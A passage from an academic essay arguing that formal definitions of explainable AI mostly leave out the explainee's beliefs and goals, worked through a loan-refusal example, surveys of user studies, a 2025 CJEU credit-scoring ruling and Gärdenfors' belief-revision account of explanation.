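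REASONX is a program that lets people query a decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests. They can add constraints, such as keeping a feature fixed, and leave parts of a case open. In one example, a tree classifies water as liquid or not from the room temperature and the warmth added by a heater. Someone who enters only a room temperature of −10 °C learns that the water is liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. Ana could likewise enter only her low income and learn that the lender refuses such applicants if they have at least one other flag. The calculation would then include some of what she knows, but only because she entered it herself. The program has no separate record of her beliefs and processes her partial file like any other incomplete case.

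An *abductive explanation* offers a guarantee. It is a smallest set of features whose values ensure the output, whatever the values of the others, where "smallest" means that removing any feature would break the guarantee. In the notation of Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, a set of features $\mathcal{X}$ guarantees the class *c* that the classifier $\tau$ assigns to a case *v* if

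$$\forall x:\; \bigwedge_{i \in \mathcal{X}} (x_i = v_i) \rightarrow \tau(x) = c.$$

Ana's refusal has exactly one abductive explanation, the pair of low income and default. Neither one alone guarantees a refusal, because an applicant with only one flag gets the loan. Yu and colleagues also define a *contrastive explanation* as a smallest set of features that one could change to get a different output. Ana has two of these, her income alone and her default alone.

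All these answers describe the lender's rule correctly, and they are the same for Ana and Ben. Each learns that low income and a default led to the refusal, but each already knew about one of the two. A program given only the inputs listed so far could not determine which one each person knew about.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim make the inputs explicit. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (2022), they study explanations of why a classifier assigns a class in general. A question is a triple

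$$Q = \langle T, R, x \rangle,$$

in which *T* lists the features, their possible values and the classes, *R* is the classifier, and *x* is now the class. An explainer is a function from such questions to sets of reasons, and each reason is a set of feature values. They then state ten axioms, or desirable properties, none of which has a term for the explainee.

Their comments on the axioms do mention people. *Success* requires that an explainer always return something, which they think matters to humans such as a customer who was refused a loan. *Explainability* requires that no reason be empty, since an empty reason is uninformative. "Your income is low and your address does not match" would count as informative even to an applicant who already knew both things. *Irreducibility* forbids unnecessary information, but information counts as unnecessary only if the reason would guarantee the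 class without it. Ana's low income therefore counts as necessary, even though she doesn't need to hear it.

Together, two of the axioms rule out the short answer that would suit Ana. *Representativity* requires every case in a class to fit at least one of the reasons for that class. *Coherence* requires that no possible case fit reasons for two different classes. Suppose an explainer gave "a recorded default" as a complete reason for refusal. An applicant whose only flag is a default gets the loan, so by Representativity that applicant fits a reason for approval. The same applicant also fits the reason for refusal, which violates Coherence. The axioms are sensible if a reason has to work for every applicant, as Amgoud and Ben-Naim intend. But "you have a default on file" can be a good thing to tell Ana because she can supply the rest of the reason.

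Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, do similar work for counterfactuals, with nine axioms and a query that consists of the features and classes, the classifier and a case. They find five types of counterfactual and show that nearly all existing methods produce just one of them. Under the axiom *Weak Validity*, a suggested change has to alter the outcome if everything else in the case stays the same, so Ana could be told to clear her default. Under *Strong Validity*, the new values have to rule out the old outcome whatever the other features are. Ana would then need a higher income as well, because an applicant with a low income and an address mismatch is refused even without a default. The stronger answer is safer for Ana if she is about to move house, but the query doesn't include her plans.

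### Knowledge about the world

Logic-based methods can use background knowledge, which might seem to bring in the explainee. Yu and colleagues add a formula $\varphi$ that describes which cases can occur:

$$\forall x:\; \bigwedge_{i \in \mathcal{X}} (x_i = v_i) \rightarrow [\varphi(x) \rightarrow \tau(x) = c].$$

The explanation now has to guarantee the output only for cases that satisfy $\varphi$. In one example, the data record a person's marital status and their relationship to the rest of the household. Everyone whose relationship is "husband" is married, so an explanation that mentions that relationship can omit the marital status.

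Yu and colleagues extract such rules from the data automatically. On average, a rule held for over 99% of the cases in data they had set aside for checking. For one kind of model trained on census data, using the rules reduced the smallest abductive explanations from 7.46 features on average to 3.65. Contrastive explanations grew from 1.00 to 1.60 features, because the rules exclude changes that could not happen in isolation, such as a husband becoming unmarried while remaining a husband.

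However, the rules describe the people in the data, not the person who reads the explanation. Suppose every applicant in the lender's data with a default also had a low income. The default alone would then guarantee a refusal, so the method would report only the default. This happens to be what Ana needs, but Ben would get the same report and learn nothing from it. If instead everyone in the data with a low income had a default, the method would report only the low income, which would help Ben but not Ana.

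A shorter explanation can also be harder to follow for someone who does not know the rule behind it. Yu and colleagues give an example with the same structure as Ana's case, in which three yes-or-no features produce an output of 1 if at least two are present. If every applicant with a matching address had a low income and a default, then "your address matches our records" would be a complete abductive explanation of Ana's refusal, but it would baffle most applicants. Yu and colleagues can list the rules that an explanation relied on for a person to inspect, but they do not model whether that person already knew them.

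Yu and colleagues use $\varphi$ to state facts about the data, but it could instead state what the explainee knows, at least as long as that knowledge is true of the case. If it stated what Ana knows, namely that her income is low, the only abductive explanation would be the default. If it stated what Ben knows, the explanation would be the low income.

### Where an unnamed explainee hides

All these methods have settings that somebody has to choose, and the sensible choice may depend on the reader. The reference distribution is the clearest example. Lundberg and Lee describe the average output as what "would be predicted if we did not know any features". This "we" is an imaginary reader who knows how common each flag is but nothing about the applicant. Such a reader resembles the one in Railton's test, who could read the ideal explanatory text but did not know what was in it.

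Ana knows her income, so she is not this reader. If the reference distribution includes only low-income applicants, the average probability of a refusal is 0.36 and the scores change considerably.

| Reference distribution | Low income | Default | No address mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.485 | 0.485 | −0.075 |
| Applicants with a low income | 0 | 0.72 | −0.08 |
| Applicants with a default | 0.72 | 0 | −0.08 |

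If the reference is low-income applicants, Ana's income gets a score of zero and the default stands out. Using applicants who have a default as the reference instead produces scores that suit Ben. Lundberg and Lee's proof of uniqueness applies only after someone has decided what a missing feature stands for, so it does not determine which reference to use. David Watson's revision of Shapley values makes the choice depend on the person asking, but analysts commonly use a sample of the training data as the reference for everyone.

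The distance function, another such setting, determines how quickly a copy loses weight in LIME as it becomes less like the original. If each differing flag divides Ana's weights by nine instead of four, the scores for low income and the default rise from 0.68 to 0.82, and the score for the matching address moves from −0.32 to −0.18. A narrower neighbourhood suits someone asking about small changes to this file, and a wider one someone asking how the lender treats applicants more generally.

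For counterfactuals, the distance function can decide which advice Ana gets. Her two nearest approvals tie if every flag counts equally. If changing an income counts three times as much as removing a default, the program will recommend dealing with the default. That is good advice if the record is a mistake she can correct in a week, but bad advice if the default is genuine and she starts a better-paid job next month. Amgoud and Cooper note that counterfactual methods define closeness differently, and any definition includes assumptions about which changes are easy.

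A cap on the number of features reflects how much somebody can take in. Ribeiro and colleagues write that interpretability depends on the audience and has to allow for the user's limitations. They suggest that *K* could be "as big as the user can handle", but they use a constant and leave other values to future work. Chen and colleagues would let the user choose *k*, and set it to ten words when they explain how a model classifies film reviews. If the explanation of Ana's refusal were capped at one feature, low income and the default would tie under both methods. The program would have to break the tie arbitrarily, for instance by column order. Ana might then be given the one she already knew, because even a cap that matches how much she can take in doesn't account for what she knows.

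The vocabulary of an explanation can also assume a reader. LIME can use different features from those the model uses. For text, it uses the presence or absence of words, and for images, patches of similar pixels, because people can recognise these. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that this limits what an explanation can express. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no selection of patches will show that the tint is responsible. Amgoud and Ben-Naim consider only explanations made of feature values because these "are easy to interpret by humans". Whether they are easy to interpret depends on the features. If the lender's program stored a default as "code 14", that code would get a score of 0.485 and appear in the abductive explanation. Ben might understand it at once, while Ana would have to phone the lender to ask what it meant.

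In this literature, "user" can mean the analyst who runs the method rather than the person receiving the explanation. For example, Lundberg and Lee mention an older attribution method, DeepLIFT, in which the user chooses a reference value for each feature. State and colleagues likewise designed the outer layer of REASONX for data analysts and developers. An analyst can choose settings with an applicant in mind, but neither the formula nor its output shows whether anyone did.

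### Audiences in name only

Some definitions do mention the explainee. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) survey about 400 contributions to the field and define explainable AI as AI that, "given an audience", produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand. They stress that the audience determines which details to use and whether these have made anything clear. But they also count anything that reduces a model's complexity or simplifies its outputs as a method of explainable AI, and they measure explainability by the size of the reduction. That size, such as the number of parameters removed from a model, can be measured without an audience.

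Ciatto, Calvaresi and colleagues (2020), in *An Abstract Framework for Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, go further and give the explainee a symbol. For an agent *A*, who may be a person or a program, *I<sub>A</sub>*(*X*) is a number between 0 and 1 for how easily *A* can make sense of an object *X*. To explain a model *M* on some data *Z* is to produce another model,

$$M' = E(M, Z),$$

which should give nearly the same outputs on those data. The function *E* has no argument for the agent. The agent comes back in a test of whether the explanation is *clear*. If *R* is a representation of the original model, such as a diagram, and *R'* is a representation of the new one, the explanation is clear for *A* if

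$$I_A(R') - I_A(R) > \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a threshold.

This definition appears to use the explainee, but nobody can calculate with it yet because Ciatto and colleagues do not define *I<sub>A</sub>*. They say that agents' minds are usually inaccessible, and that it is enough to know which of two objects an agent finds easier to interpret. A researcher could perhaps find that out by asking people, which would give the test some content. The test would still concern ease of interpretation, and Ana and Ben may find "low income and a recorded default" equally easy to read. In *Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, the full version of the paper, Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues sketch a dialogue in which an explainee gives feedback and the explainer tries another representation, but they leave its formal treatment to future work.

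Merry and colleagues' definition, which names an audience, a language and a purpose, is a harder case. It comes with a formal criterion for whether a model is inherently explainable. An analyst represents the model as a network of operations and makes a claim, with evidence, about what each part does. The analyst also makes claims about how the parts combine. The model meets the criterion if valid claims cover every part and every combination. The lender's rule meets it easily, with one claim for each flag and another that any two flags lead to a refusal.

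The audience affects the criterion only through verifiability, since a claim is verifiable only if the audience accepts the method of checking it. Merry and colleagues don't represent the audience's standards formally, so one has to ask the audience. They also discuss a model that adds up 10,000 weighted features. The claim that all 10,000 combine by addition is true and formally completes the explanation, but they think it would tell most audiences nothing useful. They reject it because of an informal requirement, outside the formal criterion, that the audience understand the explanation and that the explanation serve its purpose.

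The table groups the definitions by how their formal part handles the explainee. It includes four definitions that appeared earlier, which use the explainee's beliefs or goals in the calculation.

| Definition | What one has to supply | Explainee |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley attribution (Lundberg and Lee) | Model, case, reference distribution | Absent |
| LIME (Ribeiro and colleagues) | Model, case, simplified features, distance function, cap on features | Absent |
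| Selection by mutual information (Chen and colleagues) | Model, distribution of cases, number of features | Absent |
| Counterfactual explanation (Wachter and colleagues) | Model, case, desired output, distance function | Absent |
| Abductive explanation (Yu and colleagues) | Model, case, optional rules about the data | Absent |
| Reasons for a class (Amgoud and Ben-Naim) | Features and classes, classifier, class | Absent |
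| Axioms for counterfactuals (Amgoud and Cooper) | Features and classes, classifier, case | Absent |
| Explainability for an audience (Barredo Arrieta and colleagues) | Model, measure of complexity | Named but unused |
| Clear explanation (Ciatto and colleagues) | Model, data, an undefined measure of interpretability | Named but unused |
| Inherent explainability (Merry and colleagues) | Model, claims about its parts, evidence | Named but unused |
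| Causal explanation (Halpern and Pearl) | Causal model, explanandum, what the agent knows | Used |
| Explanation by belief revision (Shvo and colleagues) | Explanandum, the explainee's beliefs | Used |
| *Behavior-Driven Explainability* | Observed behaviour, the addressee's beliefs and model of the system | Used |
| *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* | Message, the listener's probabilities and utilities | Used |

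The placement of the three definitions in the middle group is debatable. Ciatto and colleagues' definition would move down the table if someone supplied a way to measure *I<sub>A</sub>*, and Merry and colleagues' would do so if someone formally described what an audience accepts as evidence. As they stand, both give the same result for Ana and Ben unless someone first makes a judgement that the formalism leaves open.

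### How many papers test explanations on people

Several researchers have counted how many explainable AI papers report testing their explanations on people. The largest count is by Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "explainable AI". Only 253 of these also contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Suh and colleagues read those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 reported a study with people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254. Thirteen of the 128 did not report the number of participants.

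The 0.7% figure is probably too low, because Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers, and a paper can report a user study without mentioning it in the abstract. Their search terms would also miss some well-known work. The abstract of the LIME paper mentions experiments with human subjects, but it has no word like "explainable" or "interpretable" next to "AI" or "machine learning", as the search required. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the share would only be 7%. They also cite smaller surveys with higher figures. Nauta and colleagues looked at 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five had evaluated explanations with users. Wells and Bednarz surveyed 25 papers on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, and found that 17 had no user testing.

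These surveys count evaluations rather than definitions, and a method can be tested on people even if its definition doesn't mention them. Chen and colleagues showed people the ten words that their method had selected from each film review and asked them to guess whether the review was positive. The guesses matched the model's output for 84.4% of 500 reviews, slightly more than when people read the full reviews. This is good evidence that the selected words were informative, but the definition used to select them has no term for a reader. Conversely, a definition can include the explainee's beliefs even if nobody has tried it on a person. Evidence that most formal definitions leave out the explainee therefore has to come from comparing the definitions themselves. The table above supports this claim for some of the most influential methods and for recent formal work, but it covers only a selection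 of definitions.

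## Why the explainee is left out, and how good the reasons are

Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, calls the assumption behind most of these definitions *explanatory objectivism*, the view that the quality of an explanation does not depend on who asks or why. He thinks researchers assume it without arguing for it. He suspects that anyone who still holds it does so because the alternative looks like relativism, the view that all explanations are equally good. His own position, pragmatism, is that some explanations are better than others, but which ones are better depends on who wants them and for what.

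The diagnosis of objectivism fits the formulas better than it fits the researchers, who can leave the explainee out of a formula without being objectivists. Ribeiro and colleagues, for instance, said that interpretability depends on the audience, but their formula uses a constant instead of a term that varies with the audience. Researchers might leave the explainee out for five main reasons. Some would justify the omission if they were sound, while others only explain how it came about.

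### The facts are in the model

An explanation of why a program refused Ana is correct if it states what made the program refuse her, which is a fact about the program. If a definition of explanation only has to capture correctness, it doesn't need to mention a reader.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) develop the first part of this argument in detail in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithms a neural network has learned. They hold that a network that performs well on new cases already contains an explanation of its behaviour, in the computations that lead from input to output. They call this the *ur-explanation*. An explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. The test uses the network's activations, which are the numbers it calculates between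 input and output. At each layer, the activations that the explanation implies should closely match the real ones on the data in question. An explanation that matches only the final outputs is *behaviourally* faithful.

Two programs could apply the lender's rule in different ways. One adds up the flags and refuses if the total is at least two, so for Ana it calculates 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The other checks each pair of flags and refuses if both flags in any pair are present, so for Ana its three checks give 1, 0 and 0. Both programs refuse the same people, so "the program adds up your flags" is behaviourally faithful to both, but explanatorily faithful only to the first. Which program the lender runs does not depend on what Ana or Ben knows.

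This justifies defining faithfulness without an explainee, but it does not show that a good explanation only has to be faithful. A full printout of the network's calculations would also be faithful, so people need another way to choose among faithful explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree, and say that the best explanation is relative to the interpreter in two ways. It is *theory-laden* because it depends on the interpreter's concepts and prior beliefs and on what they find easy to understand, and *value-laden* because it depends on what they want to do with it. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs more precision than someone who only wants to steer it roughly.

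These concessions affect the measurement of faithfulness too. Somebody has to decide which data to use, how to measure a mismatch and how close is close enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that the tools rest on theoretical assumptions. For example, researchers who use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in a network's activations assume that only a few concepts are active at a time and that the network represents each one linearly. Once researchers have settled such questions, they can measure faithfulness without knowing who will read the result.

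Their programme also depends on the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms these networks learn. If that were false, they think, mechanistic interpretability would be hopeless. So they are not objectivists in Watson's sense, even though they locate the explanation inside the model.

### Readers can't tell true from convincing

People who need an explanation of a model usually can't check it against the model, so they can't tell a true explanation from an equally convincing false one. If researchers define the best explanation as the one that most satisfies the explainee, their methods will produce convincing falsehoods whenever these are easier to find than convincing truths. It therefore seems safer to leave the explainee out.

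The argument goes back to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a position paper on programs that process language. They separate *faithfulness*, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from *plausibility*, how convincing it is to people. The distinction is older, but they found that many researchers ignored it, and gave Lundberg and Lee's paper on Shapley values as an example. They worried about cases such as a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in such a case.

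Testing whether an explanation is useful does not remove the danger. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly led to its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights, and they make better decisions, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness. Anyone who could judge whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

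Ana is in a similar position. She knows that her income is low and that the lender refused her, so for her the probability of a default on her file is 0.2 / 0.36, or about 0.56, and the probability of an address mismatch is the same. A letter giving a mismatch as the reason would be just as credible to her as the truth, and probably more welcome, since an address is easier to correct than a bad debt.

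### Keeping truth and worth apart

The danger is real, but it does not follow that a definition should leave the explainee out, because a definition can have two parts. Let *T*(*E*, *M*, *x*) be 1 if the explanation *E* is true of what the model *M* did with the case *x*, and 0 if it is not. Let *W*(*E*, *a*) be the worth of *E* to the explainee *a*, given what *a* believes and wants. The best explanation for *a* is then

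$$E^*_a = \underset{E:\; T(E, M, x) = 1}{\arg\max}\; W(E, a).$$

The explainee does not appear in *T*, so Ana cannot make an address mismatch a candidate by wanting to hear about it. The candidates for both Ana and Ben are Ana's low income, her default, and the two together. The worth *W* then selects the default for Ana and the low income for Ben. The random highlights fail the truth condition, though they may still be useful as a warning.

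To exclude statements such as "Your address matches our records", *T* has to test whether the fact contributed to the outcome as well as whether the sentence is true. Ana could work out from this true statement that she must have a default, since she knows the rule and her own income, but the matching address did not contribute to the refusal.

The separation is hard to maintain when every explanation short enough to use is partly false. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is the normal case. An explanation loses information by simplifying the model's reasoning, so it will depart from that reasoning for some inputs. They call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask instead for ways to establish when an explanation is *sufficiently* faithful to be useful in practice. But an explanation can be useful to one person and not to another, so the truth condition now depends on the explainee.

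The simplified loan rule, which leaves out addresses, is right for 93.6% of all applicants. Among applicants with a low income and no default, it is right for only 80%, because it predicts approval for all of them, but the lender refuses the fifth whose addresses don't match. Ana will join this group if she clears her default. If "sufficiently faithful" means right at least 90% of the time, the rule is faithful enough for an analyst interested in all applicants, but not for Ana.

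The explainee's plans can therefore determine which cases to test and how much error is acceptable, but not how much error there is. The 20% error rate follows from the lender's rule and how often mismatches occur. This separation is incomplete, but it still protects Ana from convincing falsehoods, as long as somebody sets the test cases and the acceptable error before looking for an explanation she will like.

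A true explanation can also leave someone with a false belief. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on its camera made it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and at that speed a bump threw it off the road. Someone who hears only that the car was doing 50 in a 20 zone has heard the truth but might conclude that the software ignores speed limits. Catching this mistake requires knowing what the listener is likely to infer, because checking the explanation against the car would only confirm that it is true.

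Jacovi, Goldberg and their colleagues go further and do not require an explanation to be true. They hold that an explanation succeeds if it gives the explainee a *coherent* mental model, one that further observations of the system do not contradict. Faithfulness helps but is not necessary. They think that an explanation that is both readable and completely faithful is probably unachievable, and that people accept explanations from each other without any guarantee of correctness.

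Coherence requires more than plausibility, because the system's behaviour can contradict a convincing explanation. How much protection this gives depends on how many decisions someone checks. The simplified loan rule is wrong for 6.4% of applicants, so someone who checked it against ten random decisions would find no contradiction with probability 0.936<sup>10</sup>, or about 52%. With fifty decisions, the probability is about 4%. Jacovi and colleagues leave it to society or regulators to decide how much checking is required. When someone can inspect the model, as the lender can, it is safer to add a separate condition that the explanation be true.

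### Beliefs and goals seem too vague

Watson guesses that so few methods take the recipient into account because a formal definition has to be precise, and it is not obvious how to formalise subjective things like beliefs and interests.

He answers that decision theory already does so, representing beliefs as probabilities and interests as utilities. Suppose that two applicants have identical records and both get disappointing credit scores. Either could raise their score with one more unit of education or one more unit of savings, and both options take the same time and money. One wants to go back to school and the other wants to save more, so the best explanation for each differs only because of their preferences. In Watson's other example, two laboratories with the same aims are planning genetic experiments, but they differ in what they believe, because one has unpublished results which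 suggest that certain pathways are a dead end. Standard attribution software would give both applicants the same attribution scores, and would do the same for both laboratories.

Measuring beliefs and goals is harder than writing down symbols for them. Watson admits that real cases are messier than his examples, and that users may have to rank explanations informally when exact utilities and probabilities are unavailable. *Explanations are a Means to an End* proposes dealing with unknown goals by working out the worst case across a class of decision problems. If one explanation is more informative for every problem in the class, the explainer doesn't need to know which problem the explainee faces. Often, though, no explanation will be best for all of them. Someone deciding whether to dispute a default needs a different fact from someone deciding whether to look for a better-paid job, so the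 explainer may have to ask which decision the explainee is making.

Leaving out the reader's beliefs and goals still means guessing at them, because the usual reference distribution assumes a reader who knows nothing about Ana. The difficulty of knowing them therefore helps explain why the standard methods leave them out, but it is a poor reason to keep doing so.

A related worry is confirmation bias, that explainees who can adjust an explanation to their interests will adjust it until they like it. Watson has three replies. Sometimes no cases fit the comparison a user asks for, which is informative. If only a few fit, the scores will be unstable, which proper statistical tests should account for. And people should state openly which comparison they used. A lender could abuse the same freedom by comparing Ana only with low-income applicants, so that her income scored zero and a regulator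 could not see its role. Only openness helps against this, because a fifth of all applicants have low incomes, enough to make the scores stable.

### Theorems and benchmarks are cheap

A researcher who leaves out the explainee can prove that a method is the only one to satisfy certain axioms and then test it automatically on thousands of cases, while one who includes the explainee may have to recruit participants. If reviewers accept either kind of evidence, most researchers will produce the kind that takes less work. This explains the omission but gives no reason to think the resulting definitions are good.

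Some evidence suggests that the field developed this way. In *Mind the Gap! Bridging Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Human Understanding*, Keenan and Sokol (2023) write that until recently many developers relied mainly on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. According to Jacovi and colleagues, researchers typically motivate a new method by its mathematical properties, which may have nothing to do with what explainees need.

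Suh and colleagues read 109 papers that used terms such as "user evaluation" but did not test explanations on people. Some claimed that their method was explainable by design and therefore needed no experiment. Others compared their method's output with labels people had supplied earlier. Many studies that did involve people also took shortcuts. Some asked participants only whether they found something explainable, or compared the new method with an obviously worse one. Many recruited students, even when the intended users were doctors or pilots.

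Researchers could include the explainee and still have uniqueness theorems. Watson keeps the classical axioms for Shapley values and adds one called *rationality*, which requires the comparison group to serve the explainee's goals at least as well as any other group would. He proves that only one method satisfies them all. The proof depends largely on a definition, under which a group that served the explainee less well would not count as relevant. If two groups served Ana equally well, the axioms would not decide between them. Still, the theorem shows that the classical axioms are compatible with a term for the explainee.

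Automatic tests are appropriate for measuring faithfulness. In an *erasure* test, for example, researchers delete the words that an explanation marks as most important and see whether the model's output changes. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standards, involving human participants would make the test worse. But the test does not measure whether the explanation is useful to anybody, and researchers can't assume that it is. *Explanations are a Means to an End* cites an analysis of 370 studies of people who made decisions with help from AI. About half of the studies gave participants explanations, but the explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

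### One explanation for many readers

A lender may keep a single record of Ana's refusal, which Ben, his supervisor, an auditor and a court could all read. The lender can't anticipate what each of them will know. If it wrote a separate version for every reader, an auditor would struggle to compare cases, and the lender could hide a pattern by telling each applicant something different. A single explanation for everybody avoids these problems.

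This is a good reason not to tailor every explanation to an individual. It is not a reason to ignore readers altogether, because a document for many people should still suit the people who will read it. If *p<sub>a</sub>* is the share of readers of type *a*, the lender could choose

$$E^* = \underset{E:\; T(E, M, x) = 1}{\arg\max}\; \sum_{a} p_a\, W(E, a).$$

If the record has room for only one fact and most of its readers know what Ben knows, it should mention the low income. If it has room for two, it should mention both. A lender more concerned about the reader it serves worst could maximise the lowest worth instead of the average.

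Keenan and Sokol doubt that a single explanation can meet the needs of people with such different knowledge and intentions. They would rather let explainees ask questions. That would help Ana if she phoned the lender, but it would be less help to someone who reads the file years later.

Even in an audit, the right explanation depends on what its reader wants to know. Watson notes that an auditor trying to find out what a model has learned may want to see how it treats impossible cases, such as teenage grandmothers. An engineer checking whether the model works on real people may prefer to leave such cases out, and would then need a different reference distribution.

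### A ruling on credit scores

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what a company must tell someone about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from a Swiss banking-law site, recounts that a Vienna court thought the customer should receive at least the data used, the mathematical formula and her value for each factor. The court also wanted her to see the scores that other people had received under the same rule over about a year.

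The CJEU set a different standard. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how. Merely communicating an algorithm would not be sufficiently concise and intelligible. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog analysis, adds that the Court said the same about a detailed description of every step. None of this forbids a company from disclosing its formula as well. The Court suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual explanation does.

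The ruling requires a true description of the procedure the company used, and it requires that the customer be able to understand that description. The Court derived the second requirement from the customer's goals, or at least from those the law assigns her. She has a right to contest the decision, and to use it she needs to know how the company reached that decision. For Ana, a suitable letter might say that the lender refused her because of a low income and a recorded default, and that it would have approved her if either had been absent.

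The Court also provided for more than one reader. A company that regards the information as a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. An authority may therefore examine the formula while the customer gets a plain account of the same procedure.

However, the recipient in the ruling is a general member of the public, not a person with particular beliefs. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, reads it as requiring an explanation geared to the individual case. On this reading, the lender has to explain Ana's own data to her, but does not have to find out which of the data she already knows about.

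Other laws vary in how much they say about the recipient. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the United States has no general right to an explanation, although lenders there must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In the EU, the Consumer Credit Directive entitles borrowers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of an automated assessment, as Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*. Górski argues that formulas and weights often don't show borrowers how the result relates to their situation, and he wants lenders to provide a legal justification as well as a technical explanation. A justification would be easier for Ana to use to challenge the refusal. But a lender could write a plausible justification for a decision its program made on other grounds, so Ana would still need somebody to check it against the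 program.

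## The explainee as a state of belief

People rarely ask why something happened if they expected it. In *Knowledge in Flux* (1988), the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors based a definition of explanation on this observation. On his account, someone who asks for an explanation has learned a fact that clashes with their other beliefs, and a good answer reduces the clash. Whether an answer is good therefore depends on what the person believed before asking.

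Chajewska and Halpern (2013) go through the account in detail in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, a critique first presented in 1997. Let *P* be the probabilities in the person's epistemic state. The person knows a statement if its probability under *P* is 1.

The explanandum *E* is something the person already knows, so its probability is 1 and no answer can raise it. Gärdenfors therefore goes back to what the person would believe without *E*. This step, called *contraction*, removes *E* from the epistemic state and keeps as many of the other beliefs as possible. If $P^-$ is the probability after contraction, a low value of $P^-(E)$ means that *E* was surprising. A statement *X* then explains *E* if

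$$P^-(E \mid X) > P^-(E) \quad \text{and} \quad P(X) < 1.$$

In words, *X* must make *E* less surprising, and the person must not already know *X*.

In the asbestos example, someone who knows nothing about Mr Johansson's job or the dangers of asbestos needs to learn both that he worked in asbestos manufacturing and that, say, 70% of people who work with asbestos develop lung cancer. Gärdenfors therefore allows an explanans to combine general statistical statements with particular facts.

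Contraction can be ambiguous, because there may be several ways to give up a belief while keeping most of the others. But when someone's beliefs come from a probability model and a list of observations, one simply deletes the explanandum from the list and recalculates the probabilities.

### Ana, Ben and a new clerk

Ana knows the lender's rule and has observed her low income and the refusal. Deleting the refusal from her beliefs also removes what she inferred from it, that she has at least one more flag. Her contracted probability of a refusal is therefore 0.36, the chance of at least one more flag. Hearing that she has a default raises this probability to 1, so the default explains the refusal to her. "Your income is low" fails both conditions, because she already knows it and it leaves the probability at 0.36.

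For Ben, who knows about the default but not the income, the contracted probability is also 0.36. "Her income is low" raises it to 1, and "she has a default" leaves it unchanged. Van Fraassen's test for favouring gave the same numbers, but he let context determine the background beliefs *K(Q)*. Gärdenfors determines them by taking everything the explainee believes and removing the explanandum.

Now suppose that Carl, a new clerk, has read Ana's whole file but does not know the rule. He thinks it equally likely that the lender refuses people with at least one flag, at least two, or all three. Ana has two flags, so his contracted probability of a refusal is 2/3. No fact in her file can explain the refusal to him, because he already knows everything in it. Telling him that the lender refuses anyone with at least two flags raises the probability to 1.

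Gärdenfors measured the *explanatory power* of a statement by the difference between the two probabilities, $P^-(E \mid X) - P^-(E)$. Chajewska and Halpern prefer the ratio,

$$EP(X, E) = \frac{P^-(E \mid X)}{P^-(E)}.$$

They point out that raising a probability from 0.500001 to 0.51 is unimpressive, while raising it from 0.000001 to 0.01 is remarkable, although both increases are the same size. The first multiplies the probability by about 1.02, and the second multiplies it by 10,000.

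| Explainee | Statement | Probability before | Probability after | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Default | 0.36 | 1 | 0.64 | 2.78 |
| Ana | Low income | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | Low income | 0.36 | 1 | 0.64 | 2.78 |
| Ben | Default | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| Carl | The rule | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| A stranger who knows only the rule | Default | 0.104 | 0.36 | 0.256 | 3.46 |

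For one person and one explanandum, the two measures rank statements in the same order, because the person starts from the same probability for each statement. The measures can disagree when comparing people. When they hear about the default, the difference is larger for Ana than for a stranger who knows the rule but nothing about her file, but the ratio is larger for the stranger. A lender choosing what to tell Ana can use either measure, but one deciding which of several readers a sentence helps most would have to choose between them.

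### Raising a probability without explaining

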